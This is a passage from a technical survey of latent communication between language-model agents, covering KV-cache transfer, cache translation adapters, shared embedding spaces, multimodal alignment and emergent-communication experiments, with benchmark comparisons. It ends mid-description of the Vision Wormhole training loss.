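Vectors take up far more space than text. Qwen3-4B has 36 layers, and each stores eight keys and eight values per token. That makes 288 key-value pairs, with 128 numbers in each key and each value, or 73,728 numbers altogether. At 16 bits per number, the cache takes about 147 kilobytes per token. The table shows how long it takes to send 1,000 tokens' worth of each kind of message, over a fast connection between servers and over a much slower one:

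| Message | Size | At 10 Gbit/s | At 100 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | about 4 KB | 0.000003 s | 0.0003 s |
| KV cache of one layer | 4.1 MB | 0.003 s | 0.33 s |
| One hidden state per token | 5.1 MB | 0.004 s | 0.41 s |
| KV cache of all layers | 147 MB | 0.12 s | 11.8 s |

Liu, in his survey of latent communication, gives a condition for when sending vectors is worthwhile:

t_saved > t_setup + S/B + t_align + t_inject

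The left side is the time the sender and receiver save by not writing or processing text. On the right, *S* is the size of the message and *B* is the bandwidth, so *S*/*B* is the transfer time. The other terms are the times needed to set up the transfer, convert the vectors if the models differ, and insert them into the receiver.

How much time a cache saves depends mostly on what it replaces. If the sender would otherwise have to write 1,000 tokens at 50 tokens per second, a cache with few latent steps saves almost 20 seconds, enough to make even the slow connection worth using. But if the text already exists, the cache saves only the time the receiver would need to process it, which is much shorter because a model can process many prompt tokens at once.

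Sending a cache can take about as long as processing the text again. On the hardware used in *DroidSpeak* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), Llama-3.1-8B takes 4 seconds to process a 40,000-token prompt, or 0.08 seconds if it reuses a cache. The cache takes up 131 kilobytes per token, or 5.2 gigabytes for the whole prompt. Sending it over a 10 Gbit/s connection would take 4.2 seconds, so processing the text again would be slightly faster. At 100 Gbit/s, the transfer would take only 0.42 seconds, so sending the cache would be faster.

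Compression changes the balance. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration*, developed a version of LatentMAS called KITE that sends the cache of only one layer. To choose the layer, they first let the solver write an answer using the full cache, and record its last-layer hidden states. They then give it the cache of just one layer *l*, make it follow the same answer token by token, and measure how far its hidden states move:

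D_l = (1/Td) · Σₜ ‖hₜ(full) − hₜ(l)‖²

*T* is the number of tokens and *d* is the length of a hidden state. The layer with the lowest D_l becomes the key layer. Zhang and colleagues choose it once for each model, using 350 medical and mathematical questions, and keep it for all other tasks. In Qwen3-4B, it is layer 17. The agents also feed their hidden states back in at this layer during latent reasoning, so they skip the layers below it.

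For Qwen3-4B, KITE cuts the message to 1/36 of its size. The transfer time for 1,000 tokens drops from 0.12 to 0.003 seconds on the fast connection, and from 11.8 to 0.33 seconds on the slow one. Once transfer is this fast, the other terms in Liu's condition matter more. The whole system ran up to three times as fast as LatentMAS, but it was slower on competition mathematics with both Qwen models because the solver wrote longer answers.

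KITE was also more accurate than LatentMAS, and accuracy generally fell as Zhang and colleagues added more layers to the message. This counts against the argument from lost information, because a message with 36 times the capacity led to worse answers. Some of what the full cache contains must therefore reduce the receiver's accuracy.

### How well text does in a second comparison

Zhang and colleagues also compared LatentMAS with text agents again, with much less favourable results. It scored below text in 18 of 21 combinations of model and benchmark. The table compares the two papers' results for Qwen3-8B, with accuracy in percent:

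| Benchmark | Text, Zou and colleagues | LatentMAS, Zou and colleagues | Text, Zhang and colleagues | LatentMAS, Zhang and colleagues | KITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (HumanEval+) | 80.5 | 80.5 | 89.6 | 80.5 | 88.4 |
| Coding (MBPP+) | 69.5 | 74.6 | 79.3 | 74.6 | 78.5 |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 43.4 | 45.5 | 57.0 | 46.4 | 49.4 |
| Mathematics (AIME 2024) | 53.3 | 56.7 | 76.6 | 46.6 | 63.3 |

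On coding and science, LatentMAS scored almost the same in both papers, while the text agents did about 9 to 14 points better in the second. Part of the reason may be that Zhang and colleagues allowed up to 8,192 tokens of text on the coding tests, twice the limit in the earlier paper. The higher limit can't explain the science and mathematics results, for which both papers used the same limits. The mathematics benchmark has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, but a rise of 23 points is still large.

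The apparent accuracy advantage of LatentMAS therefore depends heavily on how well the text agents work. KITE's accuracy is closer to that of text, higher in 10 of the 21 combinations and lower in 11. It saves the most time on easy questions. With Qwen3-8B, an easy science question took 5.2 seconds instead of 21.9, but a competition mathematics problem took 601 seconds instead of 542. Separate audits are needed to determine whether the solver used the other agents' latent reasoning, because these scores don't measure that.

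### Sending a message and reusing a cache

Models can also exchange caches that contain no new information for the receiver. DroidSpeak does this for related models that have to process the same text. For example, a coding agent and a testing agent might both need the user's instructions and the code written so far. The testing agent already has this text, so reusing the coding agent's cache only reduces the computation needed to process it. Reuse succeeds if the receiver's answer is as good as it would have been without the cache, whereas a message is meant to improve the answer.

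Reusing another model's cache is difficult even when the two models differ only slightly. Liu, Huang and colleagues studied eight pairs of models, each pair trained from the same base model in different ways. When the receiver reused the sender's whole cache, most pairs lost more than half their accuracy on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark. On average, only 11% of the layers caused the damage, and these were largely the same for different inputs. Their system, DroidSpeak, recomputes those layers and reuses the rest, which let the receiver start its answer up to 3.1 times sooner with almost no loss of quality.

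The LatentMAS cache contains the sender's new latent steps and its processed prompt, including a question that the receiver could have processed itself. Some of the method's speed may therefore come from reusing this work rather than from a richer language. Liu's survey also warns that avoiding repeated processing isn't evidence of a more expressive way to communicate.

### What agents use today

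Agents in use today mostly exchange text. Protocols such as A2A and MCP carry text and structured data, and Zou and colleagues describe natural language as the lingua franca of systems built from several language models. Some commercial systems, including NVIDIA Dynamo and ByteDance's AIBrix, already move caches between machines to reuse them when several requests to the same model begin with the same text.

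One obstacle to wider use is that developers need access to the models' internals. To send a hidden state or a cache, they have to read it from the sender's network and insert it into the receiver's. They can do this with Llama, Qwen and Mistral models because the weights are public. A company that rents a closed model through a text-only service can't do either step, although the model's owner could connect copies of it internally. For their agents to communicate this way, two companies would need access to each other's models and a common encoding for the vectors.

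Liu recommends latent communication mainly for closely connected agents that run compatible models and need to respond quickly. He prefers text for work between organisations and wherever people need to check what the agents are doing. He also suggests a short readable message could accompany a latent one.

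## A common space for models that differ

Two copies of a model can exchange caches because they compute with the same weights. Different models have different weights, so one model's cache may not work in another, even if their caches have the same shape. Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-0.6B both have 28 layers, and each layer stores eight keys and eight values per token, with 128 numbers in each. One model's cache therefore fits into the other without conversion. Khare (2026), in *Think Before You Speak*, replaced the smaller model's cache with the larger model's. The smaller model's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, fell from 52.7% to 24.4%, about the same as guessing.

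The shape of a latent representation fixes only how many numbers it contains. Their meaning depends on the coordinates each network learned in training, and different random starting weights are enough to change those coordinates. In *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) trained the same small network several times on images of handwritten digits. Each time, the network put the digits in different places, but the distances between them stayed about the same, as if someone had rotated or flipped a map.

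### Describing a vector by comparison

Suppose two models represent words as points in a plane, and model B's plane is model A's after a quarter-turn:

| Word | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| teapot | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| stove | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| kettle | (0.866, 0.5) | (−0.5, 0.866) |

Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In model A, "kettle" has a similarity of 0.866 to "teapot" and 0.5 to "stove". If A sends the raw coordinates of "kettle" to model B, their similarity to B's own vectors is 0.5 for "teapot" and −0.866 for "stove", so the message points in nearly the opposite direction to "stove".

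Moschella and colleagues avoid this by sending the similarities themselves. They choose a list of examples, called anchors, and describe every item by how similar it is to each one:

r(x) = (cos(e(x), e(a₁)), …, cos(e(x), e(a_k)))

Here e(x) is the model's vector for item x, and a₁ to a_k are the anchors. With "teapot" and "stove" as anchors, "kettle" becomes (0.866, 0.5) in both models, because a rotation moves the anchors along with everything else. Rescaling all the vectors doesn't change these numbers either.

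Stretching a model's space does change the similarities. If model C is like model A but with the second coordinate of every point doubled, "stove" is at (0, 2) and "kettle" at (0.866, 1). The similarity of "kettle" to "teapot" is now 0.65 and to "stove" 0.76, so "kettle" seems closer to "stove". No information has been lost, since halving the second coordinate would undo the change. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), theory shows that the representations of a common type of prediction model are determined only up to an invertible linear map, and such maps include stretches. Relative representations therefore depend on a stronger assumption, that separately trained models preserve angles.

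In practice, this holds well enough to be useful. Moschella and colleagues compared FastText and Word2Vec, two sets of word vectors trained on different texts, using 300 anchors and about 20,000 shared words. The average similarity between a word's two vectors was 0.01 in the original coordinates and 0.86 in the relative ones. They also connected one network's encoder to another's decoder without further training. A decoder trained to judge English product reviews scored 90 out of 100 with its own encoder, 83 with a Spanish one and 66 with a Japanese one. With the original coordinates, the Spanish and Japanese encoders scored 44 and 49. The losses were bigger on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, where matching encoders and decoders scored 73 to 82 and mismatched ones 31 to 62.

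The method still needs a convention, because both models have to process corresponding anchors in the same order. For the reviews, the corresponding anchors were translations of the same text. But it is much easier to agree on a list of a few hundred examples than on a dictionary of every possible vector. The larger obstacle for language models is that the decoder has to be trained to take similarities as input, while an existing language model is trained on vectors in its own coordinates.

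### One map per pair or a shared hub

A translation map is a learned function that turns one model's representations into another's. For ten models to communicate directly, they need 10 × 9 = 90 maps, because a map from A to B doesn't work from B to A. If they all translate through one reference model, the other nine each need one map in and one map out, for a total of 18. Some designs would also need a codec for each model, which is a small encoder and decoder that pack internal states into messages and unpack them. That adds ten components, but the total still grows in proportion to the number of models. An eleventh model would require 20 new maps in the direct design, compared with two maps and a codec in the design with a reference model.

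The reference model's vectors then serve as a common space, a vector space that several models can translate their representations into and read from. A drawback is that most messages pass through two maps. If each map preserved 90% of messages and the failures were independent, 81% would survive both. Two other models also can't exchange a distinction that the reference model's space can't represent.

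### Is there a common space to find?

A hub would be easier to build if models already tended towards the same representation. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that they do, even when they differ in design, training data and type of input. Its main evidence is a trend towards more similar representations as models perform better.

*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) states the hypothesis more formally. In this version, all observations come from one hidden space, a different process generates each kind of data, such as images or text, and every learning method converges to the same representation "up to some transform". If any function counts as a transform, two networks that lose no information about their inputs always share a representation, just as some dictionary connects any two of Lewis's perfect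 codes. For communication, the transform has to be simple enough to learn.

The evidence for convergence also depends on the measure. One kind of measure counts how many of each item's nearest neighbours are the same in both models. Another kind, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the overall pattern of similarities among items. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that Huh and colleagues' results showed only a very weak trend with CKA.

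*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that making networks deeper or wider can by itself raise their similarity scores. To correct for this, the study compared each score with scores computed after shuffling which items belonged together. The apparent convergence in overall structure then largely disappeared. Models still agreed on which items were neighbours, even between different types of input, but not on how far apart those neighbours were. For example, two models might both list "teapot" and "stove" as the closest words to "kettle", while one puts "stove" twice as far away as "teapot" and the other puts it ten times as far.

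*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) objects that the local and global measures differ in both scale and what they compare, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret. Its own tests also favour convergence in structure over exact geometry. But the question isn't settled. *From Plato to Aristotle* discusses four studies that used different criteria and reached conflicting conclusions about the same models.

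These measures show how similar two representations already are, but not whether one can be translated into the other. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested translation directly in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, using embedding models, which turn a whole passage into one vector. Their system, vec2vec, gets a million vectors from each of two models but no matching pairs, because the two sets come from different passages.

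This would be impossible with the codes in Lewis's game. If ten states are equally likely and unrelated, someone who sees only the messages from two pairs of agents can't match their codes, since all 3,628,800 possible dictionaries fit equally well. Embeddings contain more information for matching, because some meanings are more common than others and some are closer together, so each model's vectors form a cloud with a recognisable shape.

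Vec2vec has an input adapter and an output adapter for each model, with a shared network between them. To translate from model 1 to model 2, it applies

F₁ = B₂ ∘ T ∘ A₁

A₁ takes a vector from model 1 into the shared space, T processes it there, and B₂ converts it into model 2's coordinates. A second network is trained to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, while the translator is trained to make this difficult. The translator is also trained to return a vector to its starting point after a round trip to the other model, and to preserve the similarities between vectors. For one pair of models, removing any one of three of these components reduced the share of correct translations from 91% to 0%.

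A translation counted as correct if the right vector was the closest of 8,192 candidates. When two models were built on different base networks, vec2vec translated correctly 82% to 100% of the time. These pairs provide the main evidence, because models with the same base network were already so similar that they needed almost no translation for this test.

The results were worse on text less like the training data, which came from Wikipedia and search questions. On medical records, translations between models with different base networks scored between 1% and 60%. Translations to and from CLIP, a model trained on both images and text, scored between 0% and 72%. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result. Translation almost always failed with only 10,000 vectors from one of the models, but reached 81% with 50,000.

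Vec2vec is consistent with Gröger and colleagues' findings because it can bend and stretch the space, so it doesn't need the two models to agree on distances beforehand. It supports the idea that a common space can be learned for short texts and models trained for similar purposes. However, Vec2vec trains each translator on two models, so the experiments didn't test whether one space could serve ten. It also translates one vector per passage, which is much simpler than translating all the keys and values a language model needs to continue reasoning.

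A common space carries a security risk too. Jha and colleagues translated vectors from an unknown model into the space of a known one, then used existing tools to recover text from them. For some pairs of models, this revealed information from 80% of a sample of corporate emails. Agents' messages could also become easier for outsiders to read if the agents adopted a widely known space.

### Translating caches between language models

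Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, trained an adapter to combine the caches of two different language models. Both models first process the same prompt. At each layer, the adapter puts the sender's and receiver's keys for a token side by side and computes a correction to the receiver's keys. It does the same for the values. In simplified form:

R′ = R + g · (α ⊙ Δ)

R is the receiver's original cache, and Δ is the proposed correction. The weights α control how strongly the correction affects each part of the layer, and g switches it on or off for the whole layer. The receiver keeps its own representation of the prompt and adds information from the sender. Fu and colleagues report better accuracy and efficiency than when the models communicate through text.

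The method matches tokens by position, so it doesn't work if the two agents have read different text. The adapter is also large. For Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen3-0.6B, it has 478 million parameters (956 megabytes), over two-fifths the size of the two models combined.

*Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026) made the adapter smaller by compressing keys and values together into a short vector before computing the correction, and by removing the adapter from layers where it had little effect. Averaged over four multiple-choice benchmarks, the receiver alone scored 23.6% and Cache-to-Cache 29.1%. A 13-megabyte version of Latent Cache Flow scored 31.3%, and a 107-megabyte version scored 32.9%. An even larger version, with a wider channel, did worse than the 107-megabyte one.

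On two of the benchmarks, the 107-megabyte version beat a hypothetical system that always picks whichever of the two models is right, so the receiver must have correctly answered some questions that neither model got right alone. This could be due to collaboration, but training the adapter might also have made the receiver better at answering multiple-choice questions.

A second version handles different contexts by condensing the sender's whole cache into a fixed-size summary. Rossi and colleagues gave two agents five paragraphs each, with each set containing half the evidence for a question. With the summary, the receiver's answer exactly matched the correct one 25.3% of the time, compared with 20.5% when the sender wrote a message of up to 200 tokens. The summary method also took 94 milliseconds instead of 502. But a receiver that read all ten paragraphs scored only 16.8%, so access to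 the evidence can't explain the whole advantage. The summary method had trained on questions from the same benchmark, while the other methods had not. Both agents were copies of Qwen3-0.6B, so the experiment didn't test different contexts and different models together.

Khare's method, CacheFuse, needs no adapter. It mixes two caches of the same shape:

fused cache = θ · (sender's cache) + (1 − θ) · (receiver's cache)

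When Qwen3-4B used about half of its own cache and half of the larger Qwen3-8B's, its accuracy on the OpenBookQA benchmark rose from 78.0% to 86.6%, slightly above the 85.0% that Qwen3-8B scored alone. This pair was unusually compatible. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge was still 83.5% when the 8B model's cache completely replaced the 4B model's, though it was 39.2% in the opposite direction. When the smaller model was the sender, mixing caches improved accuracy by at most one point, and for the 4B and 8B models, sending text did better on all four benchmarks.

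These gains use the mix that scored best on the test questions themselves. When Khare chose θ on separate questions, the receiver did slightly worse than it did alone in three of eight cases, all with the 0.6B and 1.7B models. The comparison with text is also uneven, because the text sender had to write one sentence of background without solving the question, an instruction Khare took from *Cache-to-Cache*. The cache had no such restriction, so it could carry some information about the answer the sender was likely to give.

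### Rebuilding the receiver's cache

A receiver that already has the question needs much less from a message than one that doesn't. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *See What I See, Know What I Think*, measured the difference by sending caches between two copies of Qwen3-4B. They divided the cache into 288 groups, one for each key-value pair the model stores per token, then set some groups to zero.

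When the receiver could see the question, it reached 88.3% accuracy on grade-school maths with only ten groups, compared with 91.7% with the whole cache. When it couldn't, accuracy stayed low with up to 150 groups, but reached 83.4% with 250 and 88.0% with all 288.

Ten groups chosen at random did just as well, so this result doesn't mean that ten groups hold most of the message. It suggests that the receiver was mostly relying on the question in its own prompt. Messages that contain very little information can therefore score well on tests in which both agents see the question, as in Cache-to-Cache.

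Chen and colleagues designed their adapter to translate the whole cache. It first removes the position information from the sender's keys. Each group then passes through its own small network into a group at a similar depth in the receiver, and the adapter adds the receiver's own position information. Training has two phases. In the first, both models read the same text, and the adapter learns to reproduce the cache the receiver would have built itself:

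L = Σ (‖K̃ − K‖² + ‖Ṽ − V‖²)

K and V are the receiver's real keys and values, K̃ and Ṽ are the translated ones, and the sum covers every layer and group. In the second phase, the adapter learns to help the receiver produce correct solutions, with the question hidden half the time.

These are the accuracies in percent when Qwen3-8B sends to Qwen3-4B. The adapter trained on questions like those in the first three rows, but not on the last three benchmarks:

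| Benchmark | Receiver alone, sees question | Text, sees question | Cache, sees question | Text, question hidden | Cache, question hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 82.4 | 89.4 | 91.8 | 28.0 | 91.4 |
| Harder maths (MATH-500) | 44.2 | 63.2 | 83.4 | 69.4 | 81.6 |
| Science (ARC-Challenge) | 89.2 | 91.0 | 93.0 | 23.7 | 93.6 |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Redux) | 65.0 | 79.4 | 77.9 | 25.2 | 77.1 |
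| Medicine (MedQA) | 47.7 | 66.5 | 66.3 | 22.9 | 64.6 |
| Elementary science (OpenBookQA) | 88.0 | 87.0 | 89.6 | 23.2 | 90.0 |

The adapter passes on enough information for the receiver to solve problems it has never seen. Across six pairings of Qwen3 models with the question hidden from the receiver, it beat both text and Cache-to-Cache in 33 of 36 comparisons. Text is a weak baseline in this setting, because the sender could have copied the question into its message and the receiver would then have matched the scores in the first column. The translated cache still beats those scores for this pair, although training on similar questions may help with the first three benchmarks.

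When both agents saw the question, the cache beat text in all six pairings on every benchmark it was trained for. Among the other benchmarks, the cache did better in all six pairings on OpenBookQA, but text did better in all six on MMLU-Redux and in five of six on MedQA.

Mistral-7B and Qwen3-4B are a harder test because they come from different companies and split text into different tokens. During training, Chen and colleagues matched the two models' caches only where a token from each ended at the same character. When both models were given the question, the translated cache beat text on all six benchmarks, partly because Mistral's text was often unhelpful. On grade-school maths, Qwen3-4B scored 82.4% alone, 72.3% with Mistral's text and 90.4% with Mistral's translated cache. When Qwen was not given the question, the cache beat text on the three benchmarks used for training but lost on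 the other three, so the map was not a general-purpose translator.

In a further experiment, two senders read separate documents before any model was given the question. With Qwen3-8B as the sender model and Qwen3-4B as the receiver, the receiver gave an exactly correct answer 56.0% of the time using the senders' combined translated caches, and 35.9% of the time using the full text of all the documents. Since the text left nothing out, the likely explanation for the gap is that the adapter had 5,000 steps of training on this task and the text receiver had none.

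The messages take up 27 to 30 megabytes per question, compared with 3 to 4 kilobytes for text. Adding agents makes this worse, even without translation. Rossi, Raghunath and colleagues found in *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication Gives 94% CacheBack* (2026) that full caches from three copies of Qwen3-8B, each reading long documents, left the receiver without enough room to answer.

The adapters also take up space. With the layer sizes Chen and colleagues give, an adapter for a 36-layer Qwen3 receiver has about 300 million weights. Ten such models would need 90 adapters, with about 27 billion weights in total. A hub would need far fewer adapters, but nobody has shown that a cache remains usable after passing through two of them.

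### Separating shared thoughts from private ones

Matching whole caches doesn't reveal which parts of two agents' representations have the same meaning. Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Communication in Multiagent Collaboration*, claim that it is possible to recover this under certain conditions. They treat the agents' hidden states H as the product of a smaller set of hidden causes Z, which they call latent thoughts:

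H = f(Z)

Nobody observes Z or knows the function f. In the paper's example, two agents recommend a way to get to the airport. Luggage and speed influence the first agent, which chooses a car. Speed and punctuality influence the second, which chooses a train. Speed is a shared thought, while luggage and punctuality are private.

The method looks for the explanation with the fewest dependencies. The true explanation has four, because each of the two agents depends on two thoughts. Suppose someone replaces "speed" with a mixture, u = speed + luggage. The second agent depends on speed, which now equals u − luggage, so its state appears to depend on u, luggage and punctuality. The total rises to five, and the method rejects the mixture.

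Zheng and colleagues prove that the thoughts two agents share can be separated from those they don't, provided that:

1. the function f is smooth and loses no information, so that the hidden states determine the thoughts;
2. the agents' states vary enough to reveal every dependency;
3. the learned model reproduces the distribution of hidden states exactly, with as few dependencies as possible.

The paper states similar results for private thoughts and for which agent has which thought. The result for private thoughts is harder to see in the airport example. Replacing "luggage" with luggage + speed leaves the total number of dependencies at four, so counting them rules out this mixture only if some part of the first agent's state depends on luggage alone.

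Even where the theorem applies, it separates only groups of thoughts, not individual thoughts, so two thoughts that both agents share could remain mixed together. It also recovers thoughts only up to relabelling, so it doesn't identify any of them as "speed".

On artificial data with known causes, the method separated shared and private parts as predicted. For real language models, Zheng and colleagues built ThoughtComm. It uses an autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input and reconstruct it, to extract the thoughts from all the agents' hidden states together. Each agent then receives the thoughts relevant to it as extra input vectors, alongside the usual text messages.

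In a debate between three copies of Qwen3-1.7B, ThoughtComm scored 93.0% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 75.8% for agents fine-tuned for debate and 43.6% for a single answer. With LLaMA-3-8B on grade-school problems, ThoughtComm scored 68.4%, slightly below the 69.2% from fine-tuning. These results show that the extra vectors helped, but they can't confirm the theorem, because no one knows the true thoughts of a language model. A useful control would add vectors from an autoencoder that isn't trained to separate the thoughts.

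The system also doesn't yet connect models that differ. According to *Mind meld* (2025), an article from MBZUAI, a university involved in the work, the approach assumes that the agents share a base model. Zijian Li, one of the researchers, says in the article that the approach did worse than ordinary language on creative and open-ended problems.

### Can a newcomer join?

People can learn a language from a few of its speakers and then use it with the rest. By this standard, the systems for language models don't yet have a common language. Chen and colleagues' method, Cache-to-Cache and Latent Cache Flow all need a new adapter for every new pair of models. ThoughtComm's autoencoder takes in all the agents' states at once, so adding an agent would change its input size and require retraining. CacheFuse can include a new model without training, but only if the model's cache has the right shape,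 and Khare tested it only on models that share a tokenizer.

Relative representations come closest to a common space for different models, since a new encoder can work with an existing decoder once it has processed the anchors. But the evidence comes from text and image classification and image reconstruction, which require much less from a message than joint reasoning does.

The Mistral and Qwen results show that new tasks are a problem even for familiar pairs of models. New versions of a model may also be a problem, but none of these language-model experiments trained an adapter on one version and tested it on the next. DroidSpeak gives reason to expect trouble, because it found that reusing a whole cache worked badly even for most models trained from the same base. A company that updates its model every few months might have to replace every adapter connected to it.

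A direct test would connect ten models through a hub and then freeze all their maps. An eleventh model would learn its own two maps by communicating with only one of the ten. The researchers would then pair it with the other nine on tasks that none of the maps had been trained on, and hide the question from the receiver. The test would need two controls: a receiver that gets no message, and one that gets the same information as text, which a new language model can already read without any of this preparation.

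## Multimodal encoding: images, sound and text in one code

Agents can differ in what they observe as well as in how they compute. One agent might see a kettle through a camera, another might hear it whistle, and a third might read "The kettle is hot". To share a single code, they have to map the photograph, the recording and the sentence into the same vector space. Their messages also have to be about the kettle, because vectors in the same space could still encode something incidental, such as the brightness of the photograph.

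### Putting pictures and sentences in one space

A joint embedding space is a vector space in which training has placed matching images, sounds and texts close together. The best-known example is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). They trained its image encoder and its text encoder on 400 million captioned images from the internet.

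Each training step takes a batch of images with their captions, turns them all into vectors, and computes the cosine similarity of every image to every caption. With three pairs, the result might be:

| | "a kettle" | "a dog" | "a red van" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a kettle | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Photo of a dog | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Photo of a van | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

The correct pairs are on the diagonal. Training treats each row as a multiple-choice question and turns the similarities into probabilities:

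p(caption j | image i) = exp(sᵢⱼ / τ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ / τ)

Here sᵢⱼ is the similarity of image i to caption j, and a lower temperature τ exaggerates the differences. With τ = 0.1, the kettle photo's own caption gets a probability of 79%. The same calculation is done down each column, where the right photo for the caption "a kettle" gets only 67%, because the photo of the van is also fairly similar to that caption. Contrastive training minimizes the average of −log p for the correct matches, which raises the similarities on the diagonal relative to the others.

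*ImageBind* (Girdhar, El-Nouby and colleagues at Meta, 2023) extended the method to six kinds of data: images, text, sound, depth, heat and motion. Of the 15 possible pairings, it trained on only the five that include images, such as images and sounds from the same videos. Sound and text also became aligned with each other, without any training on sound-text pairs, because each had been aligned with images. This kind of training is less helpful for distinguishing sounds when the difference between them isn't visible.

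### Why images and captions stay apart

Images and texts stay partly separate in a joint space. In *Mind the Gap* (2022), Liang, Zhang and colleagues found that CLIP places images in one region and captions in another, even when a caption matches an image. They called this the modality gap.

The formula above helps explain it, because the loss depends only on how much better the right caption fits than the wrong ones. If you add 0.6 to every number in the table, the similarity of matching pairs rises from 0.3 to 0.9, but the probabilities stay the same. The loss also never compares two images with each other, so a photo of a kettle can be closer to a photo of a dog than to the words "a kettle".

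Liang and colleagues traced the gap to the start of training. An untrained encoder puts all its outputs in a narrow cone, and encoders with different random weights have different cones. Contrastive training then keeps the cones apart. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2024) found that captions also contribute to the gap because they leave out much of what an image shows. For a kitchen photo, the image alone doesn't determine whether the caption will mention the kettle, the stove or the tiles behind them.

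The gap does little harm to an agent that searches for the best caption, because it only has to rank captions against one another. It matters more if an agent has learned to act on text vectors and then receives an image vector. Even if the nearest caption is the right one, the image vector lies in a region the agent has never had to interpret.

### Agents that could discuss noise

A message is grounded if its use depends on the thing it is supposed to be about. Success at an image game doesn't establish this, since agents trained on photographs could also communicate about visual noise. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, found this with both versions of the game by Lazaridou and colleagues, in which the two agents see either the same photographs or different ones of the same kinds of object. These are the success rates in percent, where guessing would give 50%:

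| Trained on | Tested on same photographs | Tested on different photographs | Tested on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs | 100 | 72 | 95 |
| Different photographs | 98 | 83 | 87 |

A code such as "the target has the larger first number" works as well for noise as for beavers. But the 83% in the harder game shows that the symbols depended on something different photographs of a beaver share, though that might not be anything a person would call a beaver.

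Bouchacourt and Baroni also swapped the target and the distractor in 1,000 pairs of noise images. The sender's preferred symbol changed more than 99% of the time, which they take as a sign that it was comparing the two images. This is weak evidence by itself, because a sender that named each image with one of 100 equally common symbols would also change its symbol 99% of the time. But they report the same patterns with only two symbols, where a sender that named images using both symbols equally often would change its symbol only half the time.

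The agents' internal vectors support the same conclusion. For every pair of test photographs, Bouchacourt and Baroni measured how similar the two photographs' vectors were in the sender, in the receiver and in the vision network that supplied the agents' input. After successful training on the same photographs, the sender's and receiver's similarities had a correlation of 0.98 with each other, but only 0.33 with the input's. The agents had built a common space that differed from the input's. For example, two avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the input and −0.27 in the sender, while a cabin in a field and a telephone had a similarity of 0.02 in the input and 0.94 in the sender.

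*Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) notes that most agents of this kind get their images through a fixed, pretrained vision network. Experiments with them therefore show how the language relates to the network's output, not how agents learn to see. In this case, the fixed network strengthens the result, because it had learned to recognise kinds of object and the agents largely discarded that information even though it was available to them.

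### A sender that sees and a receiver that reads

Evtimova, Drozdov and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Communication in a Multi-Modal, Multi-Step Referential Game*, gave the two agents different kinds of input. The sender sees a photograph of a mammal. The receiver has a dictionary description of every candidate, averaging about nine words, and must pick the mammal in the photograph. In the standard setup, they exchange 32-bit messages for up to ten turns, and the receiver decides when to stop.

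The receiver's first choice was right 86.0% of the time for 60 mammals seen in training. A harder test added ten mammals that were new to the agents. For these, the receiver ranked the right description in its top seven out of 70 up to 45% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. With ten kinds of insect instead, the figure was 16.9%, or 27.4% when the receiver could focus on particular words in the descriptions.

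In this design, the agents can't succeed by comparing the brightness of two images, because the receiver has no images. The messages must connect something in the photograph with the right description. But when the list of mammals is fixed, the agents could number them. Six bits can encode 64 numbers, and each message has 32 bits. If the sender learned to send 17 for wolves and the receiver learned to pick description 17, they would succeed without any part of the message meaning "fur" or "tail".

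The results on new mammals are better evidence of grounding, because a code that only numbered the familiar mammals would have no entry for them. Longer messages helped with the new mammals but made little difference for familiar ones, as you would expect if the extra bits described properties that different animals share. The sender could still be relying on the background of the photograph, since a signal for "water" would help the receiver find the description of an aquatic mammal, whatever the animal looked like.

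Evtimova and colleagues also point out that the two agents could use separate sets of messages, so one might not understand its own messages if another agent sent them. They add that fixed strings of bits do not allow for syntax.

### Vision Wormhole: text sent through the image input

Language models that accept images turn each one into a series of vectors called image tokens, which they process alongside word embeddings. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Wormhole*, use this input to pass internal states between different models. They released the method in February 2026 and later revised the paper. A message travels in five steps:

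1. The sender reads its prompt and then takes a fixed number of latent steps, rescaling each hidden state to the usual length of a word embedding.
2. An encoder condenses these hidden states into 1,026 vectors of 512 numbers each, or about one megabyte at 16 bits per number. The message is this size regardless of the number of steps.
3. An affine map, which multiplies each vector by a matrix and adds a fixed vector, converts the message into the coordinates of a reference model. A second affine map converts it into the receiver's coordinates.
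4. The receiver's decoder turns the message into a correction Δ and a strength g between 0 and 1. It adds these to X̄, the image tokens of a fixed dummy image, to give X = X̄ + g · Δ.
5. The receiver processes X as it would any image, together with its own instructions.

The agents have the same four roles as in LatentMAS, and the last agent reads the messages from the other three before it writes the answer.

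Each model's encoder and decoder train without any other model. The model first reads a text in the normal way, which gives a target hidden state h_text and target probabilities p_text for the next token. It then receives the text only through the altered image tokens, and training reduces

‖h_vis − h_text‖² + 0.25 · KL(p_text ‖ p_vis) + 0.1 · (size difference)²

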